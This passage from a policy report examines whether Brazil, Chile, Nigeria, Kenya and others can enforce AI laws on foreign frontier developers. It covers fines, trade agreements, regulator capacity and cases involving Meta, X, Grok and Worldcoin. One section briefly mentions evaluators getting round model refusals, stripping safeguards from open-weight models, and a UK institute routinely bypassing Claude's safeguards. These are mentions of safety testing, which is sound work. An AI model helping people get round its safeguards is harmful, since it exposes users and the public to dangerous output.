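If the developer has too little property in Brazil, the government would have to collect the fine where the developer keeps its money. US courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and they apply the same principle to fines. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a law is penal if its purpose is to punish a wrong against the public rather than to compensate a private person. California's statute on foreign money judgments, based on a model that many other states use, excludes fines and other penalties. Brazil could not avoid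 this by having one of its own courts confirm the ANPD's fine, because the judgment would still be for a fine.

The EU also struggles to enforce its laws against companies based abroad. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company with no European office, a total of more than €90 million. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said the company was ignoring the authorities, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against its managers. If European authorities cannot make a small American company pay large fines, Chile is unlikely to manage it with only a territorial clause in a statute.

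Private damages awards are easier to enforce abroad than regulators' fines. If a Brazilian wins damages from a developer, a California court can recognise the judgment, provided that the Brazilian court had jurisdiction over the company and gave it proper notice. The civil liability chapter of Brazil's bill, which makes harm easier to prove, might therefore allow claimants to collect money from a foreign developer when the ANPD could not collect its fines.

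Orders to change a product face further obstacles. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida found that the video platform Rumble did not have to obey a Brazilian Supreme Court justice's orders in the United States, because nobody had delivered them through the treaties between the two countries or asked an American court to enforce them. A US court might also refuse to enforce an order that restricted speech protected by the American constitution.

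Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, unless it would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Brazil and China have a treaty on judicial assistance, but it covers civil and commercial matters, so an administrative fine would again be difficult to collect. Brazil could also struggle to obtain documents, because China's data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If an ANPD investigation counts as law enforcement, DeepSeek might need Beijing's permission to hand over its test records, even if it wanted to cooperate.

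### Local presence, source code and trade agreements

A duty to appoint a representative would solve some of these problems, but trade agreements restrict it in some countries. Chile's and Peru's agreements with the United States bar them from requiring a US company to open an office or be resident in the country as a condition of supplying services from abroad. Mexico accepted a similar rule in its agreement with the United States and Canada. All three agreements contain exceptions, and they probably allow a duty like the EU's, because a developer can meet it by hiring a local law firm. A duty to open a subsidiary would be much more likely to breach them.

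Brazil has no free trade agreement with the United States, so it has more freedom to require foreign developers to have a local office. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services restricts such requirements only in the sectors a country has agreed to open.

Newer trade agreements also stop governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. Mexico's agreement with the United States and Canada contains this rule, with an exception for regulators conducting a specific investigation. Chile, Peru and Vietnam accepted a narrower version in the trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP, but neither the United States nor China is a member, so OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot easily rely on it. The rule would rarely affect the duties in these AI laws, because summaries of training data and reports on safety tests are not source code. Datasets are not source code either,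 so the rule would rarely limit the most intrusive power in Brazil's bill, which lets the competition authority order access to the datasets used to train and test high-risk systems when it investigates a suspected breach of competition law.

A powerful trading partner can object even without a trade agreement to rely on. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's policies on digital trade and other subjects, under a law that allows the United States to respond with tariffs. A Brazilian government that wanted to force an American developer to open an office would have to consider how tariffs might hurt Brazilian exporters.

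## Whether regulators can enforce the laws

A local representative gives a regulator someone to contact, but the regulator still needs staff who can judge the reply and a way to make ignoring it worse for the developer than answering. Its enforcement capacity depends on staff, budget, technical skill, powers to obtain information, penalties and independence, and it can be strong in some of these and weak in others. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has many specialists who test AI models but no power to issue fines. Brazil's ANPD fined TikTok's Brazilian company R$153.7 million in August 2026 but is still building its first AI centre.

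### A bigger ANPD with more to do

The ANPD began work in November 2020 inside the president's office, with 36 management posts and a staff entirely on loan from other public bodies. ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) reports that it became a separate legal entity in 2022 and that a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency, like Anatel and Anvisa, in September 2025. Congress confirmed this by law in February 2026. Its new status gave the agency more control over its own administration, 200 permanent specialist posts and five-year terms for its directors, up from four.

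On the day of the provisional measure, the ANPD also became the enforcer of ECA Digital, the new law on children's online safety, which covers parental supervision, age checks, video games and advertising. If Bill 2338 passes, the ANPD will have to divide its staff between AI, child safety and the protection of personal data throughout Brazil.

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, had 50 staff in 2021 and 412 in October 2026 (Queiroz, *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, 2026). But 188 of them were on loan and 171 were temporary, and nobody had yet filled the permanent posts. In May the ANPD asked the government for a recruitment exam to hire all 200 specialists (MLex, *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam*, 2026). The exam will take place in 2027 and offer only 50 immediate vacancies (Gullino, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*,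 2026).

But the discretionary budget of Brazil's data protection agency fell from R$38.1 million in 2022 to R$14.0 million in 2025, according to figures its then president, Waldemar Ortunho, gave the Chamber of Deputies. This budget covers costs such as computers, offices and contractors, but not the permanent payroll. For 2026, the government proposed about R$15.6 million (roughly $2.9 million) for the agency and R$205 million for Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. Ortunho (2025) estimated in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* that the agency's planned expansion would require R$39.0 million that year, two and a half times the proposal.

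In the text of Bill 2338 in Gomes's report, Article 74 requires the executive to give the ANPD the "necessary" resources within two years. It names no sum, so a finance ministry could provide very little and still claim to have complied. It is also unclear when the two years would begin. Most of the chapter on supervision takes effect on publication, but Article 74 is in another chapter, which takes effect after 730 days. Read literally, the deadline might therefore be four years after publication.

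The agency's output has grown more slowly than its staff. Queiroz reports that by October 2026 it had concluded 8 of its 36 sanction proceedings and only 2 of the 19 items on its rule-making agenda for 2025 and 2026. Rules on AI were among the unfinished items. Enforcement became stricter this year. In *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, Palhares (2026) counted 24 new sanction proceedings by the end of July. However, 21 of the 36 proceedings concern organisations that did not answer the agency's routine check on whether they had appointed data protection officers. These cases are minor but relevant to frontier developers, whose most likely offence under Bill 2338 would be failing to produce a document.

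The ANPD looks like a real institution with too little money and several duties that come before AI. A government that wanted only the appearance of regulation would be unlikely to increase the agency's staff eightfold.

### Technical skill and the sandbox

The ANPD's technology unit grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September and is setting up an AI centre to train specialists and give them infrastructure. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, says the agency already has cases on the use of personal data to train generative AI. It also monitors tools that people use to make sexualised images of others without their consent.

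Pay will make it hard to recruit more experts. In December the agency opened the job of leading its security incident investigations to candidates from outside the civil service, at about R$14,400 ($2,600) a month. This is roughly half the private-sector benchmark for an information security manager (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*), and frontier developers pay far more than that. The ANPD also buys expertise through the United Nations Development Programme. *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos* (Queiroz, 2026) identifies five consultancies worth about $15,000 each, on subjects that include AI. A contract of that size can fund a useful report but not a team that can test each new model.

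Some of the agency's practical experience comes from supervising trials in its AI sandbox. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 with three companies, none of them a frontier developer. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes their projects: Metatext works on the security of autonomous agents, Synapse AI on real-time railway management, and Prevvine on a medical tool that uses customised language models. The cycle dealt mainly with setting up the tests, and one finding was that the companies needed to communicate better with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which takes part in the project.

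The sandbox should teach officials how companies build on language models, and Metatext's work is relevant to the risks of frontier agents. But the participants volunteered and have good reason to cooperate, whereas a developer under investigation would give the agency less information and rely more on lawyers. The second sandbox, planned for 2027, will focus on child safety.

### How other regulators compare

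| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANPD, Brazil | 412 in October 2026, for all its duties | About $2.9 million proposed for 2026, excluding the permanent payroll | Data protection and child safety; AI duties if the bill passes |
| AI Safety Institute, India | Partner universities and research institutes do much of the work | About $2.4 million over five years for the government programme it belongs to | None; it does research and gives advice |
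| AI Office, EU | More than 125 in 2025, for all its duties | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can impose fines |
| AI Security Institute, UK | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

The budgets are not strictly comparable, because the British figure includes salaries and the Brazilian one excludes most of them. But the British institute does little except study and test advanced AI, while the ANPD's staff handle matters ranging from hospital data leaks to children's video games.

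Chile's Personal Data Protection Agency has no enforcement record to judge. The law that created it was due to take full effect on 1 December 2026, and a three-member council will run the agency. If Chile's AI bill passed soon, the agency would have to learn to enforce two new laws at once.

Nigeria and Kenya have had data protection authorities for longer. Nigeria's commission, which took its current form under a 2023 law, can fine large companies 10 million naira or 2% of their annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. Kenya's commissioner can fine a company 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower, so even the largest companies can't be fined more than 5 million shillings. Neither body was set up to test AI models, and the AI commissioner proposed in Kenya's bill would start with no staff.

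### What it takes to check a safety claim

If a developer reports that its new model will not help users make a biological weapon, a regulator can check that the report exists and is internally consistent. Evaluators need access to the model to find out whether the report is true. Ideally, they would test the version due for release, to see whether its safeguards hold, and a version without safeguards, to see what information users could get if they failed. They need biologists who can tell whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds confident, and people skilled at getting round refusals. They also need enough computing power or free API access to run thousands of attempts, and time to do so before the release.

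In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British team could routinely get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had given the institutes access voluntarily, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

Brazil's bill would give the ANPD much weaker powers over frontier models. Article 49 in Gomes's report lets it carry out or order audits of AI systems that are high-risk or "produce relevant legal effects". The ANPD could audit a hospital's diagnostic tool, and perhaps question the developer of the model behind it, but it might not be able to audit the model itself.

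The same article allows the ANPD to accredit outside institutions and give them access to data for audits and research. But evaluators cannot test a model's refusals with data alone, and the bill doesn't require developers to give anyone access before release or to provide computing power for tests.

The deletion of Article 31 left even the power to demand documents uncertain. Article 49 lets the ANPD question public bodies about their AI systems at any time, but gives it no such power over companies. For companies, the ANPD would have to rely on its "full" supervisory powers over activities that have no regulator of their own. A court might well accept that these powers include requesting the documents Article 30 requires developers to write, but stating this in the law would be safer.

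The executive's companion bill, reproduced by Marques (2025), would help regulators a little. It keeps the limit on audits, but lets the ANPD and other regulators jointly investigate models as well as applications if they have good grounds to suspect a breach. It also lets the ANPD designate general-purpose models as having "material relevance", which resembles the Commission's power to designate models with systemic risk. It attaches no particular duties to the designation, so the Chamber would have to add them to Bill 2338.

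The ANPD could do some checks without new powers. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for prohibited images in Portuguese, look for the identifier on its output, or compare the answers it gives adults with those it gives teenagers. With an open-weight model, evaluators can also remove the safeguards and test how the model behaves without them. For the largest models, they would need to buy or rent a server with several expensive chips, which is affordable for an occasional test. These methods are suited to checking compliance with duties on products, but they reveal much less about security against theft, accidents during training, or models that the developer has not released.

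Regulators can also get information from insiders. Article 46 requires the ANPD to accept anonymous complaints and protect complainants' identities, so an engineer in San Francisco could report that a company's documents were false. The ANPD would get such a tip for free but would still need someone able to assess it.

### Fines of less than two hours' revenue

Article 50 limits fines to R$50 million per infringement, but its wording is garbled. The fine is "limited, in total" to that amount, but the sentence then mentions private companies and, after a stray "or", a figure of up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. This can be read in at least three ways, which give very different maximum fines for a company with R$500 million of Brazilian revenue and one with R$5 billion.

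| Reading of Article 50 | Maximum fine on R$500 million of revenue | Maximum fine on R$5 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue, but never more than R$50 million | R$10 million | R$50 million |
| R$50 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | R$50 million | R$100 million |
| 2% of revenue for companies; the R$50 million limit applies only to others | R$10 million | R$100 million |

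The first reading seems most likely, because Brazil's data protection law uses the same two figures and clearly treats R$50 million as the ceiling. Courts also tend to interpret unclear penalty provisions narrowly. The Chamber could settle the matter by rewriting one sentence.

The maximum fine of R$50 million is about $9.2 million at 5.46 reais to the dollar. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or $5.7 million an hour, so OpenAI would earn back the fine in about an hour and 36 minutes. The second reading would make little difference. If Brazil supplied 2% of OpenAI's revenue, or $1 billion a year, a fine of 2% of that amount would be $20 million, or about three and a half hours of OpenAI's worldwide revenue.

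The EU can fine a developer that breaches its rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With turnover of $50 billion, a developer could be fined up to $1.5 billion, more than 160 times the Brazilian ceiling. The EU uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the maximum would be lower for a company growing as fast as OpenAI, but it would still be far above Brazil's.

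Fines for separate infringements can be added together. The TikTok penalty consisted of two fines of R$63.1 million and one of R$27.4 million, according to Diário da Região's *Brasil multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 mi por falhas em dados* (2026). The two larger fines exceed the data protection law's own ceiling, so either the ANPD has found a legal way to exceed it or the fines may be overturned on appeal. If a developer broke all seven requirements in Article 30 and the ANPD treated each as a separate infringement, the maximum at R$50 million each would be R$350 million ($64 million), or about eleven hours of OpenAI's revenue.

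Small fines can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. Writing a summary of training data probably costs a developer much less than the maximum fine of $9.2 million, so even a modest chance of being fined would make it cheaper to comply. But a duty that delays a release could cost more than the fine. If a delay cost OpenAI 1% of one week's revenue, it would lose about $9.6 million.

The ANPD's willingness to impose large fines is also recent. The law firm TozziniFreire had earlier counted eight sanctions but only one fine, of R$14,400. The TikTok penalty was more than ten thousand times larger. Queiroz notes that the agency's review of its first six years does not make clear whether TikTok's Brazilian company has paid.

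### The power to suspend a system

Article 50 lets regulators suspend a system temporarily or permanently, which could cost a developer more than a fine. If OpenAI earned $1 billion a year in Brazil, a full suspension would cost it about $2.7 million a day, so its losses would exceed the R$50 million fine by the fourth day. Customers would also try Gemini or Claude during the suspension, and some would not come back. For prohibited uses, the bill requires at least a fine and, if the offender is a company, some suspension of its activities.

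A suspension also hurts the people who rely on the system, so regulators are reluctant to order one and judges are more willing to pause it. A partial suspension is therefore a more credible threat. For example, the ANPD could stop a developer from offering image generation to new users without suspending the rest of the service.

The ANPD follows responsive regulation, in which officials begin with advice and move to harsher measures only if a company resists. This works best when companies believe the regulator would use its harshest measure. *Atuação parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA* (Dalmoro, 2025) used text-analysis software to compare four versions of the bill and concluded that senators had moved it away from responsive regulation. But counting words and their connections is weak evidence of how a regulator would act. Article 50 still provides sanctions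 from a warning to permanent suspension, tells officials to apply them gradually, and gives credit for cooperation.

None of these sanctions would be available at first, because Article 50 would take effect about eighteen months after the duties on general-purpose models do. Europe's thin training-data summaries date from a similar one-year gap. The ANPD could use the time to write its rules on sanctions, which the bill requires it to submit to public consultation.

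An order against a popular chatbot would also test the agency's independence. Its directors have fixed terms, and Brazil's president needs the Senate's approval to appoint them. But the government controls most of what the agency can spend. Under the companion bill, a council of up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, which the ANPD would have to implement. A council worried about American tariffs or data-centre investment could use the guidelines to discourage such an order. The agency has had only an interim president since Ortunho's term ended in November.

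Independence does not always strengthen enforcement against a foreign company. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. In Vietnam and Kazakhstan, ministries apply the AI laws, so the government could act against a developer without first persuading a separate agency, but it could just as easily tell the ministry to drop the case.

### Borrowing other people's capacity

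A small regulator can rely partly on work done abroad. If the British institute has shown that a model's safeguards fail, the ANPD can ask the developer how it has responded without employing its own biologists. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so a Brazilian official could in principle read part of the EU's file. Article 34 of Brazil's bill also lets regulators recognise foreign assessments through agreements with international accreditation bodies.

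Some evidence suggests that countries can share this work. Kenya was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The following year, members jointly tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Swahili. Kenya could not easily have organised such a test alone, and the richer members would have had less reason to include Swahili without Kenya. Data protection authorities also cooperate. The Ibero-American network, which the ANPD now chairs, began a coordinated inquiry into ChatGPT in May 2023, although the network cannot fine anyone. Ortunho lists agreements with eight partner authorities, including those of Britain, Spain and Argentina.

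Private auditors could take on some of the routine work. Article 34 allows Brazilian regulators to accredit national or international bodies to assess companies' governance measures and internal processes. Using auditors is cheaper than hiring hundreds of officials, but those who depend on developers for their fees have a reason to be lenient. They would also check procedures rather than models. The ANPD would need enough of its own experts to spot bad audits.

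Brazil's courts are probably the strongest substitute for a well-funded regulator, because prosecutors and consumer groups can sue on behalf of the public. In July 2024 federal prosecutors and the consumer group Idec sued WhatsApp over its 2021 privacy policy and asked for R$1.7 billion, about 34 times the bill's maximum fine. They also sued the ANPD because they thought it had handled the matter badly. Courts may award less than plaintiffs ask for, and such cases can last for years, but the possible sums are large enough to concern a developer's board.

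A more basic limit is that the ANPD can borrow evaluations of frontier models only if someone else has already done them. The British institute depends on developers' consent and need not publish everything it finds. If the Commission or the institute stopped testing a kind of risk, the ANPD's present staff could not take over the work. The ANPD could, however, add tests that foreign evaluators are likely to neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards hold in Brazilian Portuguese or against frauds common in Brazil. A university team could run many of these tests through an ordinary paid account, and the ANPD already works with a university team in São Paulo.

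## How technology companies have responded to orders from Global South governments

No government is known to have used a tiered AI law against a frontier developer. The closest evidence of how developers would respond comes from orders under older laws on privacy, competition and online content. Most of those orders went to social media companies, though two of the companies involved, Meta and xAI, also train large AI models. The companies have sometimes obeyed and often bargained, and Meta once threatened to leave.

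### Brazil's order against Meta's AI training

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI. Meta had changed its privacy policy the week before to allow this. Brazil's data protection law requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if people could reasonably expect that use.

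The ANPD doubted that they could. People had posted mainly for family and friends, in some cases long before the policy changed, and their posts might reveal their religion, politics or sexuality, which the law protects more strictly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* also describes a complaint that Meta treated Brazilians and Europeans unequally. The company had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find it in the privacy centre and then take eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

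Meta had five working days to comply with the order or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. It asked the ANPD to reconsider, and on 10 July the agency refused but gave it more time, because Meta said it was technically unable to confirm so quickly that it had stopped completely. Later that month Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil (Cyprus Mail, 2024). The order concerned training and did not require the suspension, so Meta may have been acting out of caution or pressuring the agency by withdrawing features from Brazilian users.

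On 30 August, 59 days after the order, the ANPD approved a compliance plan and let training resume. Meta promised to notify users at least thirty days in advance, make the opt-out form easier to reach, open it to people without accounts, and replace identifying details in the data before training. It also agreed not to train on data from under-18s' accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert.

This is the only case here in which a Global South regulator changed what went into an AI model. But leaving out Brazilian teenagers' posts would hardly affect what the model can do. The decisions also did not settle whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' data before the order, or what would happen to that data if it had.

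The change also applied only in Brazil. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that Meta had been training on American users' public posts since 2023 and had paused similar plans in Europe and Britain in June 2024, after eleven data protection authorities objected. Meta already gave Europeans better notices, so extending them to Brazil took little effort. The ANPD mostly obtained for Brazilians what Europeans were already getting, but Meta had not offered it to them until the ANPD intervened.

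The ANPD has moved more slowly in another case. According to the agency, it opened an inspection of TikTok's handling of children's data in March 2021 and was still dealing in 2026 with an appeal by TikTok's Brazilian company against the conditions attached to its compliance plan.

### The block on X

X's dispute with Brazil's Supreme Federal Court began when Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who was investigating disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions, ordered it to suspend accounts. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship. In August 2024 X removed its remaining staff from Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*. Moraes then ordered X to name a new representative, as Brazilian law requires. When the company did not, he had the whole platform blocked on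 30 August.

The court threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the block. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024) reports that X became reachable again in September through other companies' servers, and that the court ordered the telecoms regulator to cut those off too. Moraes also had R$18.35 million taken from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company.

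X gave in, suspending the accounts, naming a representative and paying R$28.6 million ($5.24 million), according to EFF (2024). The court lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days. The block had cut X off from 20 to 40 million users, according to estimates in *Musk's X to be reinstated in Brazil* (Sá Pessoa and Ortutay, 2024). X had to do little that was expensive to regain them. PPC Land (2024) counted nine blocked profiles. X did not have to change how it ran the platform in other countries.

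Some companies leave the country. Rumble, a relatively small video platform, switched off its service in Brazil in December 2023 instead of obeying orders to remove accounts.

### Nigeria's penalties on Meta

Three Nigerian regulators imposed penalties on Meta worth about $290 million in total. None of them is known to have collected the money.

| Regulator | Penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
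| Competition and consumer commission (FCCPC) | $220 million, July 2024 | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 |
| Data protection commission (NDPC) | $32.8 million, February 2025 | The commission gave it up in a settlement in October 2025 |
| Advertising council (ARCON) | 60 billion naira (about $37.5 million) | A court struck it down in June 2026 |

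The largest penalty was Nigeria's $220 million fine against Meta for violations that included abusing a dominant position and sharing Nigerians' data without permission (DW, *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations*, 2024). The tribunal that upheld the fine gave Meta sixty days to pay. It also told Meta to return to its 2016 data-sharing arrangements and to stop linking WhatsApp data to Facebook without users' explicit consent (Legit.ng, *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*, 2025).

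Meta responded to a $220m fine in Nigeria by threatening to withdraw from the country. The FCCPC called this "a calculated move aimed at inducing negative public reaction", in a statement quoted by Nairametrics (2025), and said that leaving would not cancel the fine. The deadline passed in June 2025. Two months later, Meta's services were still running and neither side would say whether Meta had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported settlement negotiations more than two years after the original fine.

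Nigeria's data protection commission investigated Meta for 17 months and found that it had used the data of more than 60 million Nigerians for targeted advertising without proper consent. The commission ordered Meta to ask for express consent, stop sending data abroad without approval, stop collecting data about people who did not use its services, and make a payment. Meta went to court. Under a settlement, the commission set aside all its orders, including the payment, on 30 October 2025. Meta admitted nothing, promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards in line with Nigerian law, and paid the commission's lawyers.

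These terms stayed secret until the newspaper Premium Times obtained them for an investigation, which allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The commission's spokesman defended the deal as a way to correct breaches without relying on fines, and mentioned privacy campaigns on Meta's platforms. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told the paper that there was no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. The privacy notices and consent options Nigerians see are part of a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. If he is right, the settlement barely constrained Meta, because the company promised only to follow a law that already bound it.

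The advertising council failed for a different reason. The Federal High Court in Lagos held that it had exceeded its powers and denied Facebook's Nigerian company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). A frontier developer could raise the same two objections against a new AI regulator.

Private claimants have since reopened one of the questions that the data protection commission gave up. On 25 September 2026 the High Court of Lagos State ruled against Meta in a suit over targeted advertising brought by an advocacy group and five individuals. The judge held that accepting general terms of service is not consent to profiling. He ordered Meta to stop processing the claimants' data unlawfully and to file an affidavit within eight weeks showing that its Nigerian operations followed the law. Rijo (2026) notes in *Meta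 loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* that the claimants had asked for $200 million and that Meta can appeal. The $100,000 in damages is trivial, but the case took only 254 days from filing to judgment, and the regulator's settlement did not prevent it.

### Kenya's orders against Worldcoin

Worldcoin kept collecting data in Kenya after the country's data protection commissioner ordered it to stop, according to Radio Generation's *Court orders Worldcoin to delete Kenyans’ data*. The company scans people's irises to prove they are human and pays them in cryptocurrency. In August 2023 the High Court in Nairobi halted the processing of new biometric data until it had heard the case (JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)). Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Worldcoin, but the two companies are separate, so the case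 is evidence about enforcement and not about AI models.

The final ruling came on 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan campaign group. The court found that Worldcoin had not assessed the privacy risks as the law required. According to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*, the court also held that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was invalid. It gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the scans of more than 300,000 people under the commissioner's supervision. Nation's *Worldcoin* (2025) reports that the commissioner later told the court that the company had done so.

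The court succeeded where the commissioner had failed, though it took almost two years. Deletion would be much harder to order for a language model. A company can erase a database of iris scans, but it would normally have to retrain a model to reliably remove one country's data.

### Grok in Asia and Brazil

The most relevant case is Grok, a chatbot made by the frontier developer xAI and available inside X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines later blocked it too.

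Malaysia restored access to Grok after twelve days and Indonesia after about three weeks. Indonesia did so "conditionally", after X gave a written commitment to prevent misuse. It said it might suspend Grok again if it found violations. xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to The News. Malaysia's regulator had meanwhile appointed lawyers to begin proceedings against X and xAI (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

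India got X to respond without imposing a block. On 2 January MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images, and warned that the company could lose its legal immunity for users' posts. Indian officials said that by 11 January X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The threat probably worked because X, unlike most frontier developers, hosts users' posts.

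Brazil also left Grok running at first, but examined X's promises more closely. On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection secretariat issued a joint recommendation, based on consumer and data protection law among other grounds. X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts. On 11 February the authorities rejected the reply because X had supplied no technical documentation or other proof that its measures worked, and their own preliminary tests suggested that Grok was still producing the images. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* describes the orders that followed, which required X to prevent such images in every version of Grok, document within five business days that its measures worked, and send prosecutors monthly reports.

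The Brazilian tests came ten days after Indonesia accepted X's written commitment. X may have filtered Grok better in Indonesia than in Brazil, but Indonesia's decision to restore access is weak evidence that the images had stopped. A block can force a company to negotiate quickly, but a regulator still has to test whether the company has kept its commitments.

X announced in mid-January that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, for all users worldwide. It blocked the generation of similar images only where they were illegal. British, European and Californian authorities were also putting pressure on X by then, so the worldwide limit cannot be credited to Indonesia and Malaysia alone. Both measures restricted Grok's image tools without requiring xAI to train a new model.

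Brazil also obtained a more ordinary disclosure when X (2026) published a compliance plan in August for the October election, as the electoral court's rules required. The plan covered political advertising, the handling of court orders and an assessment of risks to the election. X would have had little reason to write it without the rules, so they were a real but modest constraint.

### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

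The other frontier developers have faced fewer public orders from Global South governments. Google limited Gemini's election answers in India in 2024, but probably not because of the government's advisory. OpenAI's position is clearest from a private lawsuit that the Indian news agency ANI filed in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 over the use of its articles for training. OpenAI argued that the court lacked jurisdiction because the company had no office or servers in India, and that American law required it to preserve its training data while it faced lawsuits in the United States. However, it had already put ANI's website on a list of sites it would no longer collect data from. OpenAI was willing to make a small change for the future but resisted any order that would affect models it had already trained.

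The closest comparable orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek come from richer countries. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and returned four weeks later with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. Both companies changed notices and settings to return to the market, much as Meta did in Brazil.

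Brazil may produce the next cases. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, has begun monitoring how providers of AI applications and app stores are preparing for a 2026 decree that gives them new duties.

### Which tools worked

| Case | Tool | Time | Where the change applied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Regulator's order to stop | 59 days | Brazil | Notices, opt-out and a small part of the training data |
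| X, Brazil | National block | 39 days | Brazil | Nine profiles and a legal representative |
| Meta, Nigeria | Fines | More than two years for the largest, still unresolved in September 2026 | No clear change | Promises |
| Worldcoin, Kenya | Court order | Almost two years | Kenya | Collection stopped and data deleted |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | National block | Twelve days to three weeks | Partly local, partly worldwide | Limits on image tools |

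Orders to stop and national blocks produced results within weeks, whereas fines led to years of litigation, even in Nigeria, where they were by far the largest. A company that appeals against a fine can usually keep operating and hold on to the money until the case ends, so it benefits from delay, but a company whose service is blocked loses users every day until it reaches an agreement with the government. These cases suggest that the suspension power in Brazil's AI bill is a much greater threat to frontier developers than its fines.

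But the successful orders required only small changes. X had to name a representative and suspend some accounts, and xAI had to filter images that were already a serious embarrassment. None of these governments asked a company to postpone a release or retrain a model. A company that would accept a filter to end a block might well leave the country rather than accept a change that affected all its other markets.

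The cases are also not a random sample. Journalists tend to report open conflicts with famous companies, and the public seldom hears when a developer quietly adds a notice after a telephone call or ignores a letter from a small regulator. Regulators also tend to choose companies they think they can reach. The reported cases could therefore make companies look either more or less obedient than they are. The bias in subject matter is clearer, because all these disputes concerned personal data, posts or images, where any user or judge can see the harm. They are a poor guide to whether a developer would hand over the results of its tests for hacking or biological risks.

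### What it would cost a developer to leave

Brazil has more than 210 million people, 102 million active Facebook users, and more WhatsApp users than any country except India. In the last quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published such figures, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada but $4.50 in the group of countries that includes Latin America and Africa. At that average, Facebook would have earned about $460 million in Brazil that quarter, or $5 million a day. The ANPD's fine of $9,000 a day was less than 0.2% of that.

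Nigeria has less bargaining power than Brazil. Even at the same average revenue per user, its 60 million users would have brought Meta $270 million a quarter, less than the three penalties combined. The true figure is probably much lower because Nigerian advertisers spend less than Brazilian ones, so the penalties might have equalled a year or more of Meta's Nigerian revenue. That made Meta's threat to leave more credible than it would have been in Brazil, though the company stayed.

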